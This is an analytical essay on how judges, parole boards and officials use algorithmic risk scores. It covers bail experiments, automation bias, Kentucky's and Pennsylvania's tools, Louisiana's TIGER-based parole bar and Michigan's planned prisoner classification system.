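On the evidence so far, a typical bail judge who overrules a score based on the case file probably makes the forecast worse. This supports Meehl's worry that people see "broken legs", or reasons to make an exception, too often. But a rule against all departures would also stop the judges who find real exceptions. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy will suit every court, because the effect depends on who the judges are.

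A court could try to give discretion only to judges with a good record, but the same study suggests that several hundred cases are not enough to identify them. It would be more practical to control the grounds for departing from the score. A court could tell judges that an out-of-state address is not a reason to detain someone, and that a specific threat to a victim may be. Studies like this one could help courts decide which exceptions to permit.

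### A trial that would settle more of it

A better trial would need many judges. Raji and Liu point out that when one judge sees scores in alternate cases, the cases may affect each other. The judge might ignore the scores to treat everyone consistently, or might learn from the scored cases and apply the lesson to the others. Either would make the scores appear to have less effect than they would if every case had one. Researchers in other fields address this by randomising at two levels. A trial of risk scores would first randomly assign each judge to see scores in none, some or all of their cases, then randomly select which cases have scores for the judges who see some.

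It would also need far more cases. By the usual formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a fall in missed hearings from 18% to 16% needs about 5,500 cases in each group, nearly six times as many as in the Dane County analysis. Detecting a fall in violent arrests from 5% to 4% would take about 6,700 in each group. Both numbers would have to be higher because decisions by the same judge tend to be similar.

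Each judge should write down a provisional decision before seeing the score, then the final decision and the reason for any departure. This would show whether the judge disagreed with the forecast or accepted it but had another concern, such as the defendant's children. The researchers should agree beforehand on how bad each kind of mistake is, and compare judges with the tool both at the local cut-off and at each judge's own release rate. They should also record what conditions people received, so that they don't mistake the effects of good supervision for good forecasting.

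Even this would leave the outcomes of jailed people unknown. The only direct remedy is to take some of the cases where judge and tool disagree and randomly assign half to the judge's decision and half to the tool's. Few courts would accept a lottery over whether to jail someone, especially if the judge has heard evidence of a threat. They might accept one over whether the woman in the 40% band gets a weekly phone call or only a text message, and researchers could study disagreements of that kind first, at little risk to anyone.

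## How far scores change what officials decide

A score can help or harm a defendant only if it changes what the official does. A judge who has the legal right to decide may defer to the score so regularly that whoever designed the tool or wrote the decision table effectively makes the decision. The judge may also ignore the score, in which case the tool has no effect on the decision.

How often judges agree with a tool does not show which of these is happening. In the Dane County trial, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 76% of the cases where the judge saw it and 70% of the cases where the judge did not. Agreement was high even without the recommendation, presumably because the judge and the tool relied on many of the same facts. Seeing the recommendation added only about six percentage points, so the 76% figure alone could suggest more deference than there was. Most courts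 could calculate only the agreement rate for cases where the judge saw the recommendation.

### Green's criticism of human oversight

Governments often justify using an algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that take this approach. Green argues that they depend on people recognising when an algorithm is wrong, which people have not reliably shown they can do.

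Some of Green's evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system. People overlook a problem because the system gave no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence against it. Training reduces this but does not eliminate it. Green also cites studies in which people rejected good advice. The two findings are compatible, because the same person can accept bad advice in some cases and reject good advice in others. An official who departs from a tool's advice in 20% of cases may be doing so in the wrong cases.

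Finding a tool's mistakes is also hard for judges, because the court adopted the tool expecting it to predict better than they do. Explanations may not help much. Green cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong, which counts against Oswald's hope that judges would use explanations to look for errors.

His other objection is that oversight protects the people who chose the tool. An agency can advertise an algorithm as more accurate than its staff, then blame the staff when something goes wrong. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. Yet the chief and the suppliers had put the system into use, and the chief had said it was wrong 96% of the time.

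Green finds the same problem in *Loomis*. The Wisconsin justices praised risk tools for improving sentencing, then upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green argues that if a score is not allowed to change any decision, there is no reason to use it. This is a good objection to the justices' reason for upholding the sentence, but a weaker one to their rule for later cases, which lets a score be one factor among several, because such a score can change some decisions without determining all of them.

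Green says judges usually depart from scores in harmful ways, often by detaining people whom the tool would release. Later evidence is more mixed. The Dane County judge's departures were mostly lenient, and about one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the score. Green wants an agency to publish evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before it adopts a tool. That proposal doesn't depend on every judge doing worse than the score, because the judges who do better are not evidence that the oversight works if a court can't tell who they are.

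### Experiments with laypeople

Laboratory studies can measure a score's influence directly, because researchers can show the score to some people and not to others. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people online and gave each one descriptions of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, in steps of ten percentage points. Some saw only the description, while others also saw the estimate of a tool the researchers built, which had an AUC of 0.67.

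Participants earned more for better estimates. The reward for each one was

1 − (prediction − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. Someone who says 40% earns 0.84 if the defendant stays out of trouble and 0.64 if not. Green and Chen also counted false positives, using 50% as the cut-off.

| | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
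| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Seeing the score improved participants' predictions, but they still did worse than the tool alone. The differences in reward are small, partly because these outcomes are hard to predict. Of the released defendants in the data, 29.8% missed court or were arrested. If the defendants in the experiment were typical, a participant who answered 30% every time would have earned an average reward of about 0.79, slightly more than the average participant who saw the score.

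To measure influence, Green and Chen compared the average predictions about each defendant:

influence = (t − c) / (r − c)

Here c is the average prediction by people without the score, t is the average prediction by people with it, and r is the tool's estimate. If c is 30%, r is 50% and t is 42%, the influence is 0.6. The average influence measured was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

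When the tool's estimate was higher than people's unaided estimate, it influenced predictions more for Black defendants (0.68) than for white defendants (0.54). Participants also went above the tool's estimate in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race itself did not significantly predict these departures once Green and Chen accounted for other facts. Participants were reacting to facts such as previous arrests, which were more common among the Black defendants, and were double counting what the tool had already included, as Slobogin expects judges to do.

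These differences look smaller in percentage points. Where the tool's estimate was higher, seeing it raised predictions by an average of 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, and that 1.2-point gap could be due to chance. Seeing the score also improved accuracy by about the same proportion for both groups. The experiment is therefore a reason to check how a court's judges use scores for different groups, but it is not evidence that showing a score makes predictions about Black defendants worse overall.

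More confident participants did worse, and participants' ratings of the tool's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases. But they had a reasonable sense of how much the tool had influenced them. This offers some support for asking judges about a score's influence, though judges have more reason than volunteers to play it down.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found a much smaller effect. In their first study, 103 people made yes-or-no predictions about whether 50 defendants would reoffend. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction, were reminded that the program was right 68% of the time, and could change their answer. They changed it in 390 of 5,150 cases, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

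The 7.6% understates the advice's influence, because participants already agreed with the program in 71.7% of cases and had no reason to change those predictions. Seeing the advice reduced the number of disagreements by about a fifth. Participants switched to predicting no crime twice as often as they switched to predicting one, because they had started out more pessimistic than the program and most disagreements were cases where only they predicted a crime. Lenient advice does not appear to have been more persuasive, since the advice removed 26% of the disagreements in which the program predicted a crime and 18% of those in which it did not.

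The design of the two experiments probably explains much of the difference in their results. Green and Chen's participants saw the score before they answered and could move their estimate by ten points. Participants in the other study answered before seeing the score, and could then only keep or reverse their answer. If this explanation is right, judges who write down a provisional decision before seeing the score will be less influenced by it. Green lists this step among the more promising ways to improve oversight, but it could also make judges slower to accept a correct score.

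Neither experiment used judges. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) points out that volunteers like these are not experts and make predictions rather than decisions. A judge also has to weigh a defendant's liberty, family and job. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, raise the possibility that scores make people pay more attention to risk and less to these other considerations. According to Green, simulated bail and sentencing decisions by judges, law students and laypeople suggest that this happens. A score could then change a judge's decision without changing the judge's forecast, by leading the judge to give that forecast more weight.

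### Kentucky after 2011

Judges in Kentucky released more defendants without money bail after a 2011 state law made risk assessment a mandatory part of every bail decision, but the increase largely faded. According to Green and Chen's account of the research, the tool recommended immediate release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the share who got it rose only to 35% and then fell back towards its earlier level.

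The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of this increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. Megan Stevenson, the law professor who studied the reform, told the outlet that judges were "going back to their prior ways". Her article, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, covers more than a million criminal cases and reports a significant change in how judges set bail but only a small rise in the number of people released. Both can be true because people who would have paid bail go home whether or not a judge demands it. Missed hearings and crime before trial also increased.

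One possible reason for the decline is that judges see only some of the tool's mistakes. Raji and Liu model a judge who gives a tool less weight after seeing it make errors. Because judges learn about mistaken releases but not needless detentions, even a well-calibrated tool might seem too lenient to a judge who has used it for a few years.

Averages also hide large differences between judges. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* found that 15% of judges followed recommendations to release less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. When judges departed from a recommendation, they often gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. *Judging Risk* notes a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, had rejected as many as 66% of the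 pretrial office's recommendations to release. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), a legal organisation, found similarly wide variation in Kentucky and Virginia, and little or no effect on incarceration in either state. So even with a tool meant to make bail more consistent, what happens to defendants can depend heavily on which judge they get.

Researchers disagree about whether this discretion widened racial disparities in Kentucky. Stevenson's article found that risk assessment had no effect on them. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) cites another study, which found that disparities grew because judges rejected lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

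### How a recommendation can shift blame

Kentucky also provided an unusual chance to separate the effect of a score from the effect of a recommendation, because the state already used algorithms in bail cases when it introduced recommendations, according to *Who decides*, the Minneapolis Fed's account of this research. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40%.

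The recommendation affected judges' decisions even though it added no new information about risk, so judges were probably not using the tool only to learn how risky a defendant was. An earlier version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that the recommendation gave them "reputational cover". A judge who followed it can point to it if a released defendant commits a violent crime, but a judge who rejected it has to explain why.

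The formula for cut-offs used earlier shows how this could change a decision. Suppose a judge treats a missed hearing as four times as bad as a needless detention, but half of that weight comes from fear of blame. The judge's cut-off is 1/5, or 20%, so the judge detains the 400 people in the invented group's 25% band. If a recommendation to release them removes the fear, a missed hearing counts twice as much as a needless detention. The cut-off rises to 1/3, or about 33%, and the judge releases all 400, even though the judge still thinks their risk is 25%.

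Albright says only that the results are consistent with a change in the consequences judges face for certain decisions. A recommendation might also save a busy judge effort, or judges might take it as a sign of what the state expects. But in each case, whoever writes the recommendation gains some effective authority, even if judges learn nothing from it. Guidance that calls the decision table "an additional tool", as the New Orleans bench card does, can therefore understate the table's influence.

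A risk score can protect an official from blame only if other people respect the tool. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of judges' pretrial decisions, notes that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that undermine the legitimacy of both the scores and the officials who use them. In a county where newspapers regularly attack the tool, a judge may be safer ignoring it.

### Pennsylvania's ignored tool

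A sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in 2020 had almost no influence. Of the 15 criminal court judges Pruss interviewed, only two regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it affecting a decision. Others called it useless or worthless. One judge did not believe the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check.

The tool gave each defendant a score from 0 to 18, but judges never saw it because the state's sentencing commission, after public protests about racial bias, had removed the score and a chart of risk levels from what they received. Judges saw only a small box on a form, which showed "Additional Information" if the defendant was at low or high risk and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" was meant to prompt the judge to order a pre-sentence report, which might suggest an alternative to the usual sentence.

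Judges had several reasons to ignore this advice. Most already had a habit of ordering reports always, seldom or only in serious cases. In some counties, the reports contained little that a judge couldn't learn by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, so following the advice might keep a low-risk person in jail longer than the likely sentence. The label was also confusing, because people at opposite ends of the scale got the same one. One judge thought the label might make people worry about how dangerous the defendant was.

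Pruss argues that these features of the court system explain the judges' behaviour better than distrust of algorithms does. Several of the judges who ignored this tool liked others, including a more detailed one that their county used. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part, which limits the findings. Those who did were probably more interested in risk tools than most, which makes their indifference to this one more striking. The commission's analysis also found no change in how often judges ordered reports.

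This is good evidence that a badly designed prompt can fail, but it doesn't show that judges ignore risk scores, because these judges never received one. Campaigners and commission staff had much of the effective authority here, because they decided, through years of hearings, that the score would not reach the judge, which largely kept it from affecting the sentence.

### Judges and front-line staff

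A police, prison or probation officer may find it harder than a judge to reject a score. Judges have a protected position and often regard discretion as central to their work. One judge told Pruss that they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". An officer usually has a supervisor who can see and question every departure from the score. When something goes wrong, the agency shares the blame if the officer followed the tool, but otherwise the mistake looks like the officer's own.

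In the mid-Atlantic city discussed earlier, judges departed from the score more than twice as often as pretrial officers, who needed a supervisor's approval to propose a departure. The two jobs differ, so the approval rule may not explain the whole gap. But a rule that makes it harder to depart from the score than to follow it will probably discourage departures, including some good ones. Green suggests that researchers test whether requiring written reasons or a supervisor's approval prevents bad departures. Those tests would also need to count the good departures that the rules prevent.

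An employer's rewards may influence staff more than information about a tool's accuracy. In later experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, telling participants after each case whether the tool had been right did not make them follow its advice more. Paying them for correct predictions made no difference either, but paying them to follow the advice did. Each version had only about 20 participants, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. Still, an agency that praises staff for a low override rate should expect few overrides, whether or not the tool is accurate.

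Time pressure also encourages officials to defer to scores, and not only junior staff face it. A custody officer with a queue of people to process has little time to investigate a surprising score. The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not have much more time, because their hearings were very short.

The way a score is displayed also affects how much is left for the official to decide. If the screen shows a percentage, the official must judge whether 40% is high. If it shows only a label such as "high risk", that judgement has already been made, and the official can't tell whether the person barely crossed the cut-off. A recommendation also names the action, so an official who does anything else is recorded as departing from it. An agency that wants its officers to exercise judgement could show them the percentage and the facts behind it, while one that wants consistency would do better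 with a recommendation and a short list of permitted exceptions.

Direct evidence about front-line staff is mixed. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Matching a face differs from predicting a crime, but the study shows officers trusting a machine too much when nobody had ordered them to follow it. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers who used a risk score to help screen calls corrected many of its errors. Pruss notes that their decisions also reduced the gap between Black and white children that the score would have produced.

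Staff who can't openly reject a tool may resist it in less visible ways. Pruss describes research on Los Angeles police officers and on court professionals who feared that new software would monitor their work. Some delayed using it or corrupted its input data. An agency with a low override rate therefore can't assume that its staff accept the scores, because an officer who knows which answer would change a person's risk band can enter that answer without recording an override.

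### What reviews of the field studies found

The main attempt to pool the field evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. Across 22 observational studies, it found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration (odds ratio 0.63) and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome with and without the tool, where odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If courts would have locked up 50% of people without a tool, an odds ratio of 0.63 implies 39% with one. If they would have locked up 10%, it implies about 6.5%.

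Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, though a fall from 50% to 39% would matter a great deal to the people released. The larger problem is that the tools may not have caused the reductions. Viljoen and colleagues judged more than half of the studies to be at serious risk of bias and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. A county that adopts a tool may also hire more pretrial staff or elect a prosecutor who asks for less bail, and anyone who simply compared the years before and after would attribute the whole reduction to the tool.

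Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their review that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions, and that the evidence does not suggest judges rely on them too much. They give particular weight to the Dane County trial and to Virginia, where the influence of the recommendations declined over time. The Kentucky studies also fit this conclusion. Albright's result shows that a recommendation can considerably affect decisions in marginal cases, even if its average effect on a court is small.

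A judge who resists a risk score may still not be deciding independently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many facts when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If that is still true in some courts, a judge who ignores the tool may in effect be leaving the decision to the prosecutor.

The review also did not search the literature exhaustively, and most of its studies come from the United States. It covers only pretrial release, sentencing and parole, so it leaves out police officers choosing whom to divert from prosecution, prison staff deciding where to hold someone, and probation officers setting the level of supervision. These officials often have less time and job security than judges, and more need to justify departing from a score, so the finding that judges do not rely too much on scores may not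 apply to them.

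## What happens when the law makes a score binding

Judges in Kentucky and Pennsylvania could ignore a risk tool, and many did, but since August 2024 Louisiana law has barred the state's parole board from paroling any prisoner who does not have a low-risk rating. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom that investigated the law with Verite News, that no other state uses risk scores to automatically exclude large parts of its prison population from parole.

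### From services to parole

The tool is TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 initiative to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who created TIGER with the sociologist Ed Shihadeh, told ProPublica that the people most likely to reoffend were meant to get a lot of help before they went home, such as addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

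TIGER's makers also expected parole boards to use it. According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), the previous tool asked 13 questions and rated most prisoners as medium risk. Shihadeh said almost nobody got out as a result, even among people who posed little or no risk. TIGER drew on 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons, and it put most prisoners towards the low end of the scale. Nordyke helped Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence at 15, win parole in 2016 with a low-risk score calculated for the hearing. Students at LSU's law clinic later used scores to argue for other prisoners.

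LSU claims that TIGER is at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the old tool. At the time, about 42% of released people returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right about 58% of the time. TIGER improves on that if LSU's claim is correct. But overall accuracy does not show how many people with a moderate rating would have stayed out of prison, which is the figure that matters most when a law keeps those people in prison.

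### What the legislature changed

The corrections department began using TIGER in parole decisions in 2018. Louisiana law at the time normally required all three members of a panel to agree (Justia, *2020 Louisiana Laws*, 2020). An exception allowed parole with two votes, and by 2024 one of its conditions was a low-risk rating. A moderate rating therefore made parole harder to get, but the board could still grant it.

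The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) turned the conditions for that exception into conditions for any parole at all. LegiScan's *LA SB5* (2024) records votes of 28 to 11 in the Senate and 72 to 31 in the House. Governor Jeff Landry, who had campaigned against early release, signed the bill in March 2024. Under the current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, a panel must be unanimous and the prisoner must have:

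- gone 36 months without a major disciplinary offence;
- completed 100 hours of pre-release classes, if the prison offers them;
- completed drug or alcohol treatment, if applicable;
- finished a literacy, basic education or job skills course, or earned a high-school equivalency certificate;
- obtained a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the head of the corrections department.

A prisoner can meet the first four conditions by behaving well and taking courses. The fifth depends on the TIGER score, which is based mostly on facts from before the current sentence, such as past crimes, work history, age at first arrest and earlier parole violations. ProPublica reports that nothing a prisoner does in custody to reform counts towards the score. The same statute still requires the board to consider a prisoner's conduct, work and attitude in prison, but the board can no longer act on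 this information for anyone rated moderate or high risk.

About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, have moderate or high ratings. Some of them were ineligible for parole anyway, so the law does not take away a chance of parole from all of them.

### Two men with the same rating

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair. He was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence on drug charges, and had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. The parole board was due to hear his case in September 2024, but two months earlier prison officials told him in a letter that his moderate rating made him ineligible. Past parole violations weigh heavily in a TIGER score, and Alexander had violated an earlier parole, on a 1994 drug conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew.

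Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar record when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for drug offences and for carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. His warden praised the work he had done on his addictions and said Allen kept taking classes after they had stopped earning him time off his sentence. One board member asked Allen whether the tool might be wrong about him, and Allen said he thought it was. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck full time and had not broken the terms of his parole.

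Allen's success doesn't prove his rating wrong, because many people at moderate risk never reoffend. ProPublica also chose his case to make a point, and another man with the same score might have gone back to prison. Comparing the two procedures is more useful. Allen could ask three people to look at what the score left out, while Alexander could ask no one. Louisiana's statute makes no exception for someone who has become disabled since the events that raised the score, though even Slobogin, who wants officials to follow validated tools in nearly all cases, would make one.

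Former members told ProPublica that before 2024 some of their colleagues refused parole to anyone rated moderate or high, so the score already decided the outcome for prisoners whose cases those colleagues heard. Tony Marabella, a former judge who sat on the board, said he cared more about what a moderate-risk prisoner had accomplished. The law removed the members' discretion and, with it, this variation between them.

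### How much of the fall is due to the score

Parole in Louisiana has fallen sharply, but the score is only one of the causes. A later ProPublica analysis compared the two years after Landry took office in January 2024 with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

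If the board had held only 714 hearings but kept granting parole in 48% of them, it would have released about 343 people. The drop in hearings therefore accounts for the fall from 858 to 343, and the board's lower rate of granting parole accounts for the fall from 343 to 185.

The low-risk rule can explain only some of the drop in hearings. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores, or about 16 a month, compared with the roughly 74 a month it held before Landry took office. That count leaves out people who never got a hearing date, but the clean-record rule also reduced hearings when its requirement went from one year to three. Part of the drop also followed an older trend. After Louisiana made more people eligible for parole in 2017, hearings rose and then fell as the board worked through their cases.

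A board that sees only low-risk prisoners should, if anything, release a larger share of them, so the score cannot explain why the board became more reluctant. Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of his appointees have voted for release in only about 21% of their cases. Requiring a unanimous vote also reduces releases. If three members voted independently and each voted yes half the time, they would release 50% of prisoners under a majority rule but only 12.5% under a unanimity rule. Real members see the same file and tend to agree, so the true difference is smaller.

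The timing also suggests that the score was not the main cause of the decline. ProPublica reports that the state paroled 32 people a month in 2023 and six a month after the low-risk rule took effect in August 2024. But according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the board granted 71 paroles in all of 2024, also about six a month. Unless the two figures were counted differently, releases had already fallen to that level before the rule applied. In 2025, when the rule was in force all year, the board granted 114 paroles.

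The board's report likewise says that the 2024 laws are not the only reason for the decline. It points out that people convicted of violent crimes now make up over 55% of the state's prisoners, compared with about 43% in 2012. The low-risk rule was decisive for Alexander and the others whose hearings the board cancelled, but nobody has shown how many of them the new board would have released.

### A score that can exclude but not release

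In Louisiana, a moderate risk rating rules out parole, but prisoners with a low rating can still be refused. Tyrone Charles was 20 when police arrested him for armed robbery, and he received 50 years as a repeat offender. He got a parole hearing at 53, so he presumably had the low rating that the law requires. A man who runs a non-profit for former prisoners promised him whatever he needed, including housing and a job. Two of the three panel members voted to release him, which would probably have been enough before 2024 but no longer was. The third, Steve Prator, voted no. He had been police chief when the city's detectives investigated the robbery.

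Jorgensen thought the worst instruction a state could give judges was that a high score is enough for detention but not required for it. Louisiana has applied almost exactly this rule to parole, and extended it to moderate scores. An invented example shows how the rule combines the mistakes of the tool and the parole board. Of 200 prisoners, 100 would stay out of trouble if released and 100 would not.

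| | Would stay out of trouble, but stay in prison | Would reoffend, but go free |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone decides | 30 | 40 |
| Board alone decides | 40 | 30 |
| Both must agree to release | 58 | 12 |

In the last row, the tool passes 70 of the first 100 prisoners and the board releases 60% of those, or 42. The example assumes that the tool and the board make their mistakes independently. Requiring both to agree to a release prevents more crime than relying on either alone, but also keeps more harmless people in prison. A legislature can defend that choice, but it should not call it simply following the evidence, because the evidence counts only when it is against the prisoner.

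The extra crime prevention is also temporary for many of the people affected, because the score only postpones their release. The board's report describes prisoners whose scores bar them from parole but who will still leave early under "good time" laws, which shorten sentences automatically. The board now reviews these prisoners' risks and needs so that it can attach suitable conditions to their supervision, which is much closer to what Nordyke says he designed TIGER for.

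### The case for the law and the case against it

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make the system more efficient. He said hopeless applications were taking up the board's time and the prisoners who most deserved release were not getting priority. ProPublica objects that the board heard 40% fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That does not quite refute him, since a board can hear fewer cases while more people wait. But a backlog would justify hearing low-risk prisoners first, not refusing everyone else a hearing. Under McMath's bill, the board must also schedule hearings, where feasible, in the order in which people apply, which does not put the strongest candidates first.

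Supporters also argue on grounds of safety, and Landry told lawmakers that early-release programmes were returning unreformed, violent criminals to the community. According to the parole board's own report, however, about 23% of the people it paroled returned to custody over five years, while the rate for all released prisoners was nearly twice as high. This suggests that the board was choosing reasonably well while it still had discretion. It does not show that parole makes people safer, because the board picked those it thought least likely to reoffend. A better test would compare the moderate-risk prisoners the board released between 2018 and 2024 with the low-risk prisoners it released. If their return rates were similar, the board was choosing its exceptions well. Louisiana should have the records to check this, though the annual report does not include the comparison.

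ProPublica puts the yearly cost of a prisoner at about $37,000, and of someone on parole at $2,200. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara (2026), in *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More*, report a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that Landry's rollback of parole will double the state's prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. The forecast does not show what the score rule alone will cost. The larger change is probably a companion law that abolished parole, with some exceptions, for offences committed on or after 1 August 2024 (Louisiana Legislature, *Résumé Digest Act 6 (HB 9)*, 2024).

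The companion law also strengthens the main legal objection to the score rule. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime already committed. Law professor Sonja Starr told ProPublica that the rule seems to do this, because people have traditionally regarded the chance of parole as part of a sentence and a prisoner cannot lower the score. Since parole no longer exists for most new offences, the rule applies almost entirely to people who committed their crimes before it took effect.

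About half of the people who got a parole hearing in the two years before Landry took office were released, so the chance of release was substantial, although the state could answer that parole was always discretionary and that nobody had promised these prisoners release. ProPublica's two investigations mention no court ruling on the question. The legislature has shown little sign of reconsidering the low-risk requirement. The Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest Act 425 (HB 280)* (2026) describes a law that made minor changes to the parole rules for people who committed crimes as juveniles and left the requirement in place.

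Retroactivity is a moral problem as well as a legal one. Cutts would let a tool count a person's actions only if that person had fair warning. When Alexander stayed out past his curfew, he could have known that he might lose that parole, but not that the violation would help deny him a hearing decades later.

Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's reform, raises a separate objection about race and poverty. She told ProPublica that counting past employment implies that poor people should be less eligible for parole than wealthier ones. Counting drug convictions is likely to hurt Black prisoners more, because police arrest Black people for drug offences more often than they arrest white people, although both groups use illegal drugs at about the same rate. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black. These are good reasons to expect a racial disparity in TIGER scores, but its size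 is unknown because ProPublica does not report how the scores differ by race.

### Using a tool for something else

Nordyke's account of TIGER's purpose raises the question of whether a designer's intentions should limit how a state uses a tool. The fifth warning in *Loomis* was about the same problem, since Northpointe had developed COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing. The legal scholar Erin Collins has also criticised judges for sentencing people with tools built to help corrections staff manage and treat offenders.

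Purpose matters partly because different consequences need different cut-offs. Before trial, for example, jail needs a different cut-off from a phone call. A broad definition of "moderate" suits a prison offering counselling, but when the same rating prevents parole, each mistake can keep someone in prison for years longer. Even if the designers did their job perfectly, the rating could still be unfit for parole decisions.

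A change of purpose also affects which facts belong in the tool. Someone deciding who needs job training has good reason to ask about past employment, because the answer may point to a problem that training might solve. When the tool bars people from parole, their lack of past work becomes a reason to keep them in prison, and training doesn't improve the rating.

Still, TIGER already had a role in parole before Louisiana made its rating binding. LSU's 2021 article says that TIGER scores guide decisions about who should, or shouldn't, leave on parole. Its makers had used low scores to get people released, and a board that gives weight to low scores will probably give some to high ones. Nordyke's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to making the rating a bar to parole than to using it in parole decisions at all. Three former board members likewise told ProPublica that TIGER was acceptable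 as one factor among many. One of them, Keith Jones, asked why there should be a parole board under the new rule.

The legislature decided to take this power from the board. Nordyke could not prevent it, and the statute does not require a tool's makers to approve of how the state uses it. In one respect, this is what supporters of public control recommend, because elected representatives chose the consequence in a recorded vote and citizens can hold them accountable for it.

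The legislators did not choose the cut-off, however. The statute names no tool and does not say how likely reoffending must be before a prisoner stops being low risk. The head of the corrections department chooses the tool, and with it the designers' boundary between low and moderate risk. If the department approved a different tool, or its staff moved the boundary, hundreds or thousands of prisoners could gain or lose the chance of parole without another vote. The board used to make decisions about individuals, but it now has less say over a moderate-risk prisoner than whoever set the boundary.

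### Scores inside prison

A score can also determine how someone lives in prison. Michigan's corrections department plans to test a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels from 1 December 2026, in selected men's prisons. *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC* (Mathews, 2026) reproduces the department's announcement. The department holds about 32,000 people at four levels (I, II, IV and V). Those at higher levels have less freedom of movement and may have less access to vocational training and higher education. Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, is helping to develop the system.

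It is not yet clear whether staff or software will decide Michigan prisoners' security levels. FOX 2 Detroit's *A.I. being used in Michigan prisons to reduce inmate violence* says that prisoners will receive a security level based on the system's determination, which suggests the software's answer will be final. But the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, relaying a report by the technology outlet Futurism, says it is unknown whether the algorithm will make decisions or only give staff recommendations. The department's director, Heidi Washington, calls the tool "dynamic, objective", but that description could fit either arrangement.

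The department expects the system to predict future violence about 30% more accurately but, according to bzh.life, has not explained how it calculated this figure. If the old system had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase would bring it to 0.78, which would be very good for a tool of this kind. If the department meant a 30% increase in the old system's margin over chance (an AUC of 0.50), the new AUC would be only 0.63.

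Unlike Louisiana's rule, Michigan's plan would keep classifications under continual review. The department says it will use current data instead of reviewing on a fixed schedule. A prisoner might therefore lower his level by behaving well, which Alexander could not do with his TIGER score. But a new disciplinary report could also raise a prisoner's level overnight, and he could lose his place on a course before anyone had heard his side.

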